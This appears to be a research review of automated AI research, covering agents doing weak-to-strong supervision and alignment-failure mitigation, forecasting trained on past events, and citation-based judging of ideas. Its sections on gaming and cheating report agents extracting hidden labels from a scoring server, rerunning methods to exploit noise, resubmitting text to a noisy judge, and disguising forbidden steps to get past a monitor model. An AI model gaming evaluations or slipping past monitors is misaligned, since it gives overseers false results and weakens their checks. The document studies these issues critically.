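"Weak" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose these are 60%, 75% and 80%. The PGR is then (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75, so the student has recovered three quarters of the gap. A student that is only as accurate as the weak model scores 0, and a less accurate one gets a negative score.

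The researchers can calculate the PGR because they have the correct labels and hide them from the agents. People supervising a system smarter than themselves wouldn't have these labels, so they couldn't calculate the ceiling. A high PGR therefore shows that a method works on tasks people can already grade, and it is a further assumption that the method would work on tasks they can't.

### 0.97 against 0.23

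The researchers ran nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. Each had its own workspace, code for training models, and working versions of earlier methods. The agents could read each other's findings on a shared forum and copy each other's code. They sent their predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. Each agent got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight the training gives to each example, and then decided for itself what to try. In earlier trials, making agents follow a fixed sequence of steps had worsened results.

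Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

Many of their methods were attempts to work out which of the weak model's labels to trust. One method, which scored 0.78, estimated how often the weak model was wrong on different kinds of example, combined these estimates with the strong model's initial guess, and trained on the corrected labels.

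The comparison with people favors the agents. The two researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent any method. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions and so keep whatever happened to do well on the test set. Neither advantage seems big enough to explain the difference between 0.23 and 0.97, but the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

### How the agents gamed the score

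The researchers had tried to make the tasks hard to game, and the agents still found several ways that none of them had predicted:

- In a mathematics task, the model had to say whether an answer was correct. An agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model's labels.
- In a similar task about code, agents wrote tests and ran the code to see whether it worked.
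- Some agents trained the same model many times with different random starting points, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next.
- Agents also extracted correct labels from the server. If an agent resubmits its predictions with one answer changed and the PGR rises, the new answer must be right. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

The first two would be sensible ways to find the right answer in ordinary work. They count as cheating only because the experiment was meant to study learning from a weak teacher, and the PGR does not measure whether the student learned anything from the teacher. The researchers therefore ran the main search on the chat task, which was harder to game. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, at around ten for hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026)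 says that the team detected and disqualified entries that used such hacks.

### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The researchers took two of the methods that agents had found on the chat task and applied them to mathematics and code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The better one had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied heavily on guesses the strong model made before training, and these were much less accurate for code.

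The main experiment used two small models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. When the team used one of the agents' methods to train Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the score rose by only half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method that scored 0.78, so the trial is not direct evidence about the one that scored 0.97. The researchers suspect they asked the large model for its initial guesses in too crude a way. They also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

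### Ten failures that already had tests

A second study, published in August 2026, began with faults that researchers already knew how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to find ways of training ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer because the user believes something else |
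| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that comes wrapped in a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
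| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it couldn't change the paper after seeing the result. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, then read the code and rejected any method that used data from the benchmarks or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Each approved method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

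The agents tried to raise their score on three to five benchmarks per failure. They knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the questions. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

This is the PGR formula with a perfect score as the ceiling. A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps scores 0.4, the same as one that closes 40% of all three. An ordinary average would give the first method 0.57. If a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved, it scores zero, so agents can't succeed by concentrating on the easiest test.

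A model could also become safer by becoming useless, so the researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. This check allows small losses because it rejects a method only when the trained model's entire margin of error lies below the original model's score range. It also can't detect damage to other abilities, such as writing code.

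### Checks on tests the agents had not seen

For each failure, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents. For all ten failures, the method that scored highest on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. When agents had only one benchmark to work on instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over.

The researchers then used the secret benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen ones with Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every kind of failure and length of conversation. The researchers also applied the methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and these improved too. The Petri results are the better evidence, because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods.

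A trained model can behave better than the untrained model and still show a lot of bad behaviour. In two of the study's runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

The researchers used a model to search the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating, and it flagged 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, the agent either built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the monitor. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The true rate could be higher than 2.4%, since Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases and a model may miss tricks devised by another copy of itself. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

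In a final experiment, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The winning method used only about 2,400 examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training. The agent was also trying to raise the early version's Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test in this experiment.

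### One idea each from 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team implemented the ideas and scored them on the same benchmarks as the agents' methods. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

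The study does not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers couldn't see their scores and try again. Research ideas rarely work the first time, and the agents had roughly 150 scored attempts at each failure. Taking the best of 150 also inflates the result, because if equally good methods each received a slightly random score, the highest would look better than it was. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, so the agents had very little to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the human ideas. The study adds that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

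Even so, an agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers that trained the models, while the people were paid $150 an hour. A fairer test would give people the same evaluator and several days, as in the first study, but have them invent new methods instead of tuning old ones.

The team gave some agents a human idea to start from, and these agents did about as well as those that chose their own. In the first study, however, giving each agent a different starting direction helped a lot. The newer agents may not have needed this help because they used a stronger model and began by reading a survey of earlier research. Since that survey consisted of other people's ideas, the experiment doesn't show that the agents could do without human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on a technique published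 in 2023.

### Who did the hard part?

An obvious objection is that people had done the hardest part before the agents started. They had noticed that weak-to-strong supervision was a useful stand-in for supervising smarter systems, found a way to measure it and built datasets that were difficult to game. The agents then searched for a high score, which is closer to engineering than to the open-ended research that the agents in the NeurIPS experiment did badly. Anthropic concedes much of this, saying that it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and that most alignment problems are less neat.

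Experience with AlphaEvolve supports the objection. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems and found that the choice of evaluator greatly affected the results. The system sometimes exploited loopholes in a badly designed evaluator, and it did much better when an expert in the problem wrote its instructions. In one geometry problem, it found only mediocre constructions until the researchers told it that a better size was possible. It eventually reached that size. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a later system of the same kind that still requires people to design an "unhackable evaluator" by hand. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

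Choosing a metric is even harder when the researcher isn't sure what a good result looks like. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs at the research group Arcadia Impact, in which four to six Claude agents worked on a task for about 16 hours. In one run, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post, and a model judge scored each version. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the judge's scoring was noisy, so they kept resubmitting the same text until it got a high score.

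In another run, the agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so that further training would not remove it. Their methods got the maximum score almost immediately, so the score could no longer measure improvement. The agents then made up harder tests and used them to improve their methods. The group considered this by far its most successful run, and a repeat went similarly. This is evidence against the view that people must always supply the metric, although the agents were still working from a goal that a person had clearly stated.

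The best reply to the objection is that many useful questions can be scored, and someone has to write each evaluator only once. Georgiev and colleagues say that preparing a problem for AlphaEvolve usually took them no more than a few hours. Other experts spent months, but the two reports are compatible, since getting an evaluator right may take much longer than writing a first version. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists uses in DNA sequencing, electricity grids, chip design and delivery routes. In each, people already had a quantity they wanted to improve but had not found the best way to do so. The same was true of the ten alignment failures, whose benchmarks were mostly public before the agents started work.

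*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity. The paper recommends this approach for safety problems that people can express as one or a few numbers. It also recommends tracking some metrics that the search doesn't optimize, because the gains on the final tests were smaller than the search results had suggested.

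People did supply much of the insight, as the objection says, but a good method is just as useful when someone else chose the metric. The reliance on human insight does limit how much of alignment research agents can take over in this way. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge research that is harder to verify, but the failed trial on Sonnet 4 gives little support for that so far.

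The wording of the August study became more cautious on this point. Its first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that an "objective benchmark" decided whether a fix worked. The later version drops "reliably" from the title and "objective" from that sentence, and describes the benchmarks as proxies for how a model behaves in use. Someone still has to judge whether improvements on ten such proxies make a model safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

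Agents also have no benchmark to work on when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have written one. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, so an agent could test very few ideas. For these slower failures, Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict whether an experiment will succeed, so that researchers run only the most promising experiments.

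## Forecasting: using past events in place of waiting

Anyone can check a forecast once the event has happened. If a model gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election, the result will be public, and no expert has to judge the model's reasoning. To avoid waiting for results, researchers ask about events that have already happened but that the model doesn't know about.

### Turning an old event into a question

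A language model's knowledge ends roughly where its training data does, so it has to forecast anything that happened later. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used this to make 5,120 training questions automatically:

1. They fixed a date and collected news articles published before it.
2. Using only those articles, their system wrote a yes-or-no question about something that would be settled after that date.
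3. A language model with access to later news decided whether the event had happened. The researchers discarded questions that it couldn't settle confidently.
4. The model in training saw only the earlier articles and gave a probability.
5. A formula compared the probability with the outcome and produced the reward.

The events were days to several weeks ahead and came from areas such as politics and business. The same steps can produce questions about how many citations a paper will receive or how an experiment will turn out.

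Yes-or-no questions make the reward noisy, because a model that reasons badly is still right about half the time. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses questions whose answers are mostly names and places, such as whom Ukraine's parliament would confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025. A model wrote 744,963 questions from 248,321 news articles for the training set, and filtering left 52,183 of those questions.

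### The Brier score

Most of this research grades forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% always scores 0.25.

A forecaster gets the lowest average score by reporting an honest probability. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% will score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 100% will average 0.30 and a forecast of 50% will average 0.25. Statisticians call a formula that rewards honesty in this way a proper scoring rule. *Future-as-Label* used another proper scoring rule, the log score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. It is the logarithm of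 the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

### Leakage

The method fails if information from after the chosen date reaches the model, a problem called leakage. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives examples of several kinds.

A model's training data may run later than its developer states. OpenAI gave October 2023 as GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. It may have guessed, because in October the press had already discussed a possible visit.

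Search engines also leak later information. A search for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, returned results about US politics, although the date only became associated with politics in 2021. Some pages had the wrong date, and the ranking of others probably reflected what became important later. To avoid this, Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly snapshots of the news instead of live search, and gave the model only articles published at least a month before the question's resolution date.

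Even the choice of question can reveal the answer. In 2021 someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model answering in 2025 can deduce from the date that she didn't, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the question would otherwise still be open. Questions written from news articles can even contain the answer, as did over 40% of those that Chandak and colleagues had selected. When they trained a model on unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for hints.

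The usual test for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. If the model scores much better on the earlier questions, it may have memorised the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this test is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, and four of the five still did better on the older questions. A model's knowledge goes out of date after its cutoff, so its scores would decline even without leakage. The argument assumes that the published cutoffs are right, which Paleka and colleagues warn against, although Zhang and Stadie ran a further check that supported it.

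They propose two better tests. One looks for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memorised outcomes stop abruptly. The other compares the model with a similar one whose training data ended before the events in question. Both tests detected leakage that the researchers had planted in a model, and neither found any in a matching model without it. In frontier models, the tests found one sign of leakage at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five other models that had looked suspicious under the usual comparison.

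Even a small leak can improve a model's score substantially. Suppose a model would have given 50% to an event that happened, but a half-remembered headline moves it halfway to the truth, to 75%. Its Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, which is three quarters of the improvement it would get from knowing the answer.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a test that splits a model's written reasoning into separate claims and dates each one. The test can identify which fact leaked, but it would probably miss a memory that changes the model's forecast probability without appearing in its reasoning.

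The surest protection is to wait for the event. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on questions that are still open and assigns the reward once the event has happened. The agents' forecasts improved over eight consecutive days of training. This approach suits only questions that resolve quickly.

### Why it takes 400 questions

Even without leakage, a single outcome is very weak evidence about a forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) points out that a forecast of 70% can be well calibrated only in aggregate, because about 30% of such events should not happen.

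When both outcomes of every question are equally likely, a perfect forecaster says 50% every time and always scores 0.25. A biased forecaster who says 60% every time scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't. The biased forecaster beats the perfect one by 0.09 on half the questions and loses by 0.11 on the other half, so the average loss is (0.11 − 0.09) / 2 = 0.01. Each difference is 0.1 away from that average, so the standard deviation is 0.1.

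Averaging over n independent questions reduces the noise to a standard error of 0.1 / √n. For the average loss to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, n must satisfy:

$$0.01 = 2 \times \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sqrt{n} = 20 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 400$$

With 400 questions, the probability of passing the threshold is only about one in two, because the measured loss will fall below 0.01 about half the time by chance. Raising that probability to four in five takes about 800 questions. Detecting a bias of 0.05 instead of 0.1 takes four times as many questions, so 1,600 are needed for a one-in-two probability of passing the same threshold.

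Forecasting models can be hard to rank even with more than a thousand test questions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,265 questions, where lower scores are better. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202. A trained model that scored 0.190 was significantly better than o1, but one that scored 0.192 was not.

The questions must also be independent. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 answering questions about US politics in 2025, many of which depend on who wins the presidential election. If it assumes that one candidate will win and answers accordingly, it has about a 50% chance of an excellent score. A forecaster that allows for both results is much less likely to top the benchmark.

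Noise can also push a model towards overconfidence during training. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model gives one answer of 90% and another of 100%. If the event happens, the 100% answer scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, the 90% answer scores better by 0.19. The 90% answer is better on average, but the 100% answer scores better nine times out of ten. GRPO, a common training algorithm, divides the differences in reward by their spread within each group of answers, so the rare large loss counts about as much as each small win, and the model learns to be certain.

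When Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a model this way, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the range, and some were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, 7.9% were in those two tenths. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the division worsened the model's probabilities but hardly affected how often the answer it rated most likely was right. Several recent studies leave the division out.

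### What the training achieved

The table lists four studies. One is by the London forecasting startup Mantic, which described its training in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Scores in different rows aren't comparable because they come from different sets of questions.

| Study | Training questions | Reward | Before and after training | Comparison on the same questions |
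|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 10,000 from the betting site Polymarket, plus about 100,000 generated automatically | Brier | 0.215 → 0.190 | o1: 0.202; Polymarket: 0.151 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 from news | Log score | 0.247 → 0.179 | A model about seven times larger: 0.211 |
| Thinking Machines | About 10,000, generated automatically | Brier | 38.6 → 45.8 (higher is better) | Gemini 3 Pro: slightly lower |
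| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 Polymarket events, each asked about on several dates | Brier | 0.731 → 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.624 |

Ye and colleagues' scores are higher because many of their questions have several possible answers, and they add up the squared errors across all the answers to a question. Mantic's score is 0 for a forecaster who always says 50% and 100 for one with perfect foresight.

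Training helped in every study, but some of the models started from a low level. The one in *Future-as-Label* began with a score of 0.247, hardly better than always saying 50%. After training, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues' model was still well behind Polymarket's prices, and the remaining gap (0.039) was larger than the improvement from training (0.025). It still made $52 on $433 of simulated Polymarket bets, almost entirely on questions where the market was unsure. This suggests that its forecasts contained some information that the market's prices lacked. But even the untrained model made a profit, so the simulation may have been too easy.

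Mantic's result has a possible leak. Its training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, while its test questions came from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025. None of the test questions appeared in training, but the model may have learned the outcomes of some test events from later training questions or from the news supplied with them. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues avoided this by making every test forecast later than the last training outcome.

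Ye and colleagues had their model forecast each event on one or more dates, searching the news available on each date, which gave them 3,965 training tasks from the 1,028 events. Training on a single date per event reduced the Brier score only to 0.668, compared with 0.626 for several dates. The model learns from the extra dates how much to trust the evidence at different distances from the event, even though those dates add no new outcomes.

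Two tests examined what the model had learned. In one, other models made forecasts using the articles it had found. In the other, it made forecasts using the articles that the untrained version had found. Better searching improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016, and better use of the same articles improved it by about 0.06, so the model had mostly learned to turn evidence into probabilities. It still did worse than the crowd. The probability it gave to the correct answer was about two thirds of the crowd's, as a geometric average, up from about half before training.

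Chandak and colleagues' experiments show that a proper scoring rule can still be a poor reward. Their model gave one answer and its confidence in it. When they rewarded only the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases, because a correct guess made with low confidence earned very little. Rewarding only accuracy made the confidence figures useless. Adding the two rewards reduced the "Unknown" answers to about 4% and gave the best accuracy. The final 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 302 new questions.

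### The first AI win of a Metaculus Cup

In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that AI systems still trailed professional forecasters, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reports that the winner was a bot called laertes and that Mantic came second.

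In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute also put AI systems level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on its own changing set of questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, accepts that AI systems are now close to skilled humans but compares tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. One season is also a small sample unless it has hundreds of independent questions. Luck could easily decide who comes first, but it is less likely to explain why several AI systems are near the top.

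These wins are weaker evidence for training on past events than they seem. In an earlier tournament, in autumn 2025, Mantic beat most professional forecasters with models it had not trained for forecasting. Much of the progress has come from better general models and from software that helps them do research. But past events also help improve that software. A developer can give a system the news from a past date, change its instructions, and run it again on the same question. This wouldn't work with a person, who would remember the answer.

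### Questions that take decades, or never resolve

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a system built by the AI company FutureSearch gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the US would fall by half by 2040. Nobody can score that forecast for another 14 years. Scoring it may be impossible even then, because the US doesn't routinely count colds across the population.

One option is to check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. If it gives a cold vaccine a 20% chance of approval by 2035 and a 10% chance by 2040, at least one of those figures is wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures such errors by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. Suppose a model says that an event will happen with probability a and that it won't happen with probability b. The size of the error is then:

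$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right)$$

If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, they add up to 1 and V is 0. If both are 0.6, V is about 0.04, and if both are 0.9, it is about 1.02.

Chandak and colleagues cite research finding that more consistent models tend to forecast better. After their own training, errors on questions about events up to 2028 fell by 44% on one measure and 19% on another. A post about the same project, *OpenForecaster*, reports smaller reductions of 15% and 4%, and shows that the errors measured by the formula above became more common. A model can also pass this consistency check without any forecasting skill by giving every event a 50% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening.

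Another option is to score an early indicator instead of the final outcome. For the forecast about colds, this could be whether a preventive drug enters late-stage trials by 2030. That would provide feedback ten years sooner, but someone would have to judge how strongly the trials predict fewer infections in 2040, and that judgment is hard to verify. The evidence for this approach is indirect. A 2015 study found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away, so skill carries over between horizons within a year. Ye and colleagues found that training on several dates helped most with forecasts more than two weeks ahead. Neither result shows that skill at forecasting weeks or months ahead carries over to decades.

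Strategic advice is harder still, because it depends on what would happen if someone followed it. A company that opens a factory never finds out what would have happened if it hadn't. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"). Experts there thought AI systems had improved since but were still behind the best superforecasters. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. For example, companies that open factories may do well afterwards because they were already growing, not because of the factories.

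Ozzie Gooen, who develops tools for forecasting and decision analysis, has proposed a way to score advice that may never have a clear outcome. In the discussion of his essay *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, he describes it as follows:

1. An AI system or a person recommends a strategy today.
2. Everyone agrees that in ten years' time the most trusted AI evaluator available will rate the strategy on a numerical scale.
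3. Forecasting systems predict that rating now, and people use the prediction as today's score.

He suggests that the evaluation could instead wait until an AI system is good enough for people to trust it with the job. That later evaluator could be more capable than today's judges and would have information about what happened in the meantime. It could also rate a strategy that nobody followed, although it would have to estimate how that strategy would have turned out.

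However, the forecasts would predict the evaluator's opinion, not the strategy's quality. If forecasters expected the evaluator to favour a certain kind of argument, their forecasts would favour it too. The actual ratings would also arrive too late to train today's forecasters, who would have to train on questions that resolve much sooner and transfer that skill to this task. Gooen gives no experimental evidence for the proposal. His essay also suggests other ways to check strategic judgement, such as performance in strategy games.

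Researchers could test part of the proposal on historical material. They could ask today's best model to rate strategies that people wrote in 2016, and see whether forecasters who know only what was known then can predict the ratings. Leakage would be the main obstacle. To avoid it, a forecasting model would need training data that ended in 2016, which would probably make it much weaker than the models whose judgement people want to check.

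## Research impact: learning from citations and past results

It can take years to learn whether a research idea is valuable, but older papers already have citation counts. A developer can hide the counts, ask a model which of two old papers was cited more, and check the answer immediately. Asking about past events, such as elections, avoids the wait in the same way. However, a citation count is only a proxy for an idea's value, whereas the winner of an election is exactly what a forecaster is trying to predict.

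### From citations to new ideas

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, call their version of this method reinforcement learning from community feedback. By taste they mean the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. The team, based mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai, worked in three stages:

1. The researchers took 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv up to the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and labelled the one with more citations as the better one.
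2. A judge model read the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, wrote out its reasoning and picked one. It earned 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.
3. A second model, the generator, read the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and wrote several follow-up ideas, each in the form of a new title and abstract. The judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

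Two papers could be paired only if their citation counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count. A paper with 20 citations could be paired with one that had 12, but a paper with 100 could not be paired with one that had 80. The resulting dataset, SciJudgeBench, has 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them from physics.

The second stage is ordinary RLVR, since each pair has a known answer. The third has no known answers, because nobody has ever cited the generator's ideas. Tong and colleagues had the judge compare ideas instead of scoring them one at a time, because it is easier to say which of two ideas is better than to give either a number. For a group of G ideas, the reward for idea i is:

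$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(i,j)$$

Here s is 1 if the judge prefers idea i to idea j, and 0 if it doesn't. Four ideas need six comparisons. Suppose the judge's verdicts are as follows:

| Idea | Beats | Loses to | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | D | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| B | C, D | A | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| C | D | A, B | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| D | A | B, C | 1/3 = 0.33 |

Training would then make ideas like A and B more likely. The verdicts don't have to be consistent. Here the judge picks A over B, B over D, and D over A, and the win rate averages this out. The rewards in a group always average 0.5 because every comparison has exactly one winner, so four terrible ideas would get the same total reward as four brilliant ones. The reward therefore doesn't measure whether any of them is worth pursuing. In the actual training, the generator wrote eight ideas at a time, which took 28 comparisons.

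### How well the judge predicts citations

The researchers showed the judge each test pair twice, in both orders, and counted it as correct only if the judge was right both times. Random guessing would therefore score about 25%. The table gives the results for the larger of their two main judges, which they trained from Alibaba's Qwen3-30B:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
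| Main test (1,000 pairs) | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, after the training period (904 pairs) | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Mathematics, after training only on computer science | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Biology preprints from another site (160 pairs) | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference (611 pairs) | 76.8% | 88.5% |
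| Online attention, such as news and social media (599 pairs) | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Training helped on every test, although the gain in biology is only nine pairs and could be chance. On the main test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without special training. The trained judge scored about one point higher, which is too small a lead to mean much, and GPT-5.4 did better on computer science, by 87.5% to 83.5%. Still, the training brought a fairly small open model up to GPT-5.4's level.

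Part of the improvement came from learning to ignore the order of the papers. The smallest model in the study scored 5.3% before training, far below random guessing, which means it was mostly choosing by position. It scored 61.9% afterwards. The larger models had less of this problem initially, so more of their improvement probably reflects better judgement about the papers.

Leakage is a concern with old papers because the model may already have seen their citation counts. When the judge compared two computer vision papers from 2018, it claimed in its reasoning that one had over 10,000 citations. The best evidence against leakage is a test on 194 pairs of papers published after Alibaba had released the untrained model, which therefore couldn't have seen them. Training still raised accuracy on these pairs from 69.6% to 81.4%.

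However, the researchers counted those citations in July 2026, when all 194 pairs had been public for less than 11 months. The judge can evidently predict which papers will attract attention quickly, but Tong and colleagues define impact as all the citations a paper will ever receive, and they acknowledge that some influential papers start slowly. The tests on older papers cover longer periods, but the judge may remember how those papers did.

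### What citations reward

Researchers cite a paper because they build on it, because it is the standard reference for a tool, because its topic is fashionable, or because everyone else cites it. Only the first reason has much to do with the quality of the idea. Some of the judge's explanations openly rely on the other reasons. In one pair, it predicted that Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models would beat a paper on extracting information from text, partly because of Google's "brand power". In another, it picked a report on a new language model over a paper with formally verified proofs because the report's topic was trending. Tong and colleagues praise the judge for not "overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield".

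Both predictions were correct. As advice on what to study, though, the same reasoning would send researchers towards topics that are already crowded.

In another pair, one paper introduced a new benchmark and method for recognising unfamiliar images. The other was an overview of YOLOv11, a popular program, built by other people, for detecting objects in pictures. The judge chose the benchmark paper, reasoning that an overview is a smaller contribution than a new method. The overview had more citations, so the judge's choice was marked wrong. Training on such pairs teaches the judge to stop ranking papers this way, even though many researchers would agree with its reasoning.

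The researchers matched papers by subfield and date so that the judge could not score well by favouring older papers or larger fields. The judge never saw the authors' names, although it could guess at them from an abstract that mentioned Gemini. To test more directly whether it relied on reputation, the researchers collected 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same subfield and the same three months. To test whether it relied on topic, they collected 245 pairs with closely similar titles and abstracts. The two main judges still improved by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these sets.

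The first of these controls is convincing evidence that the judge isn't just recognising famous research groups. The topic control is less decisive, because two papers on similar subjects can still differ in how fashionable their methods are. Tong and colleagues say the controls weaken such explanations but can't remove every bias.

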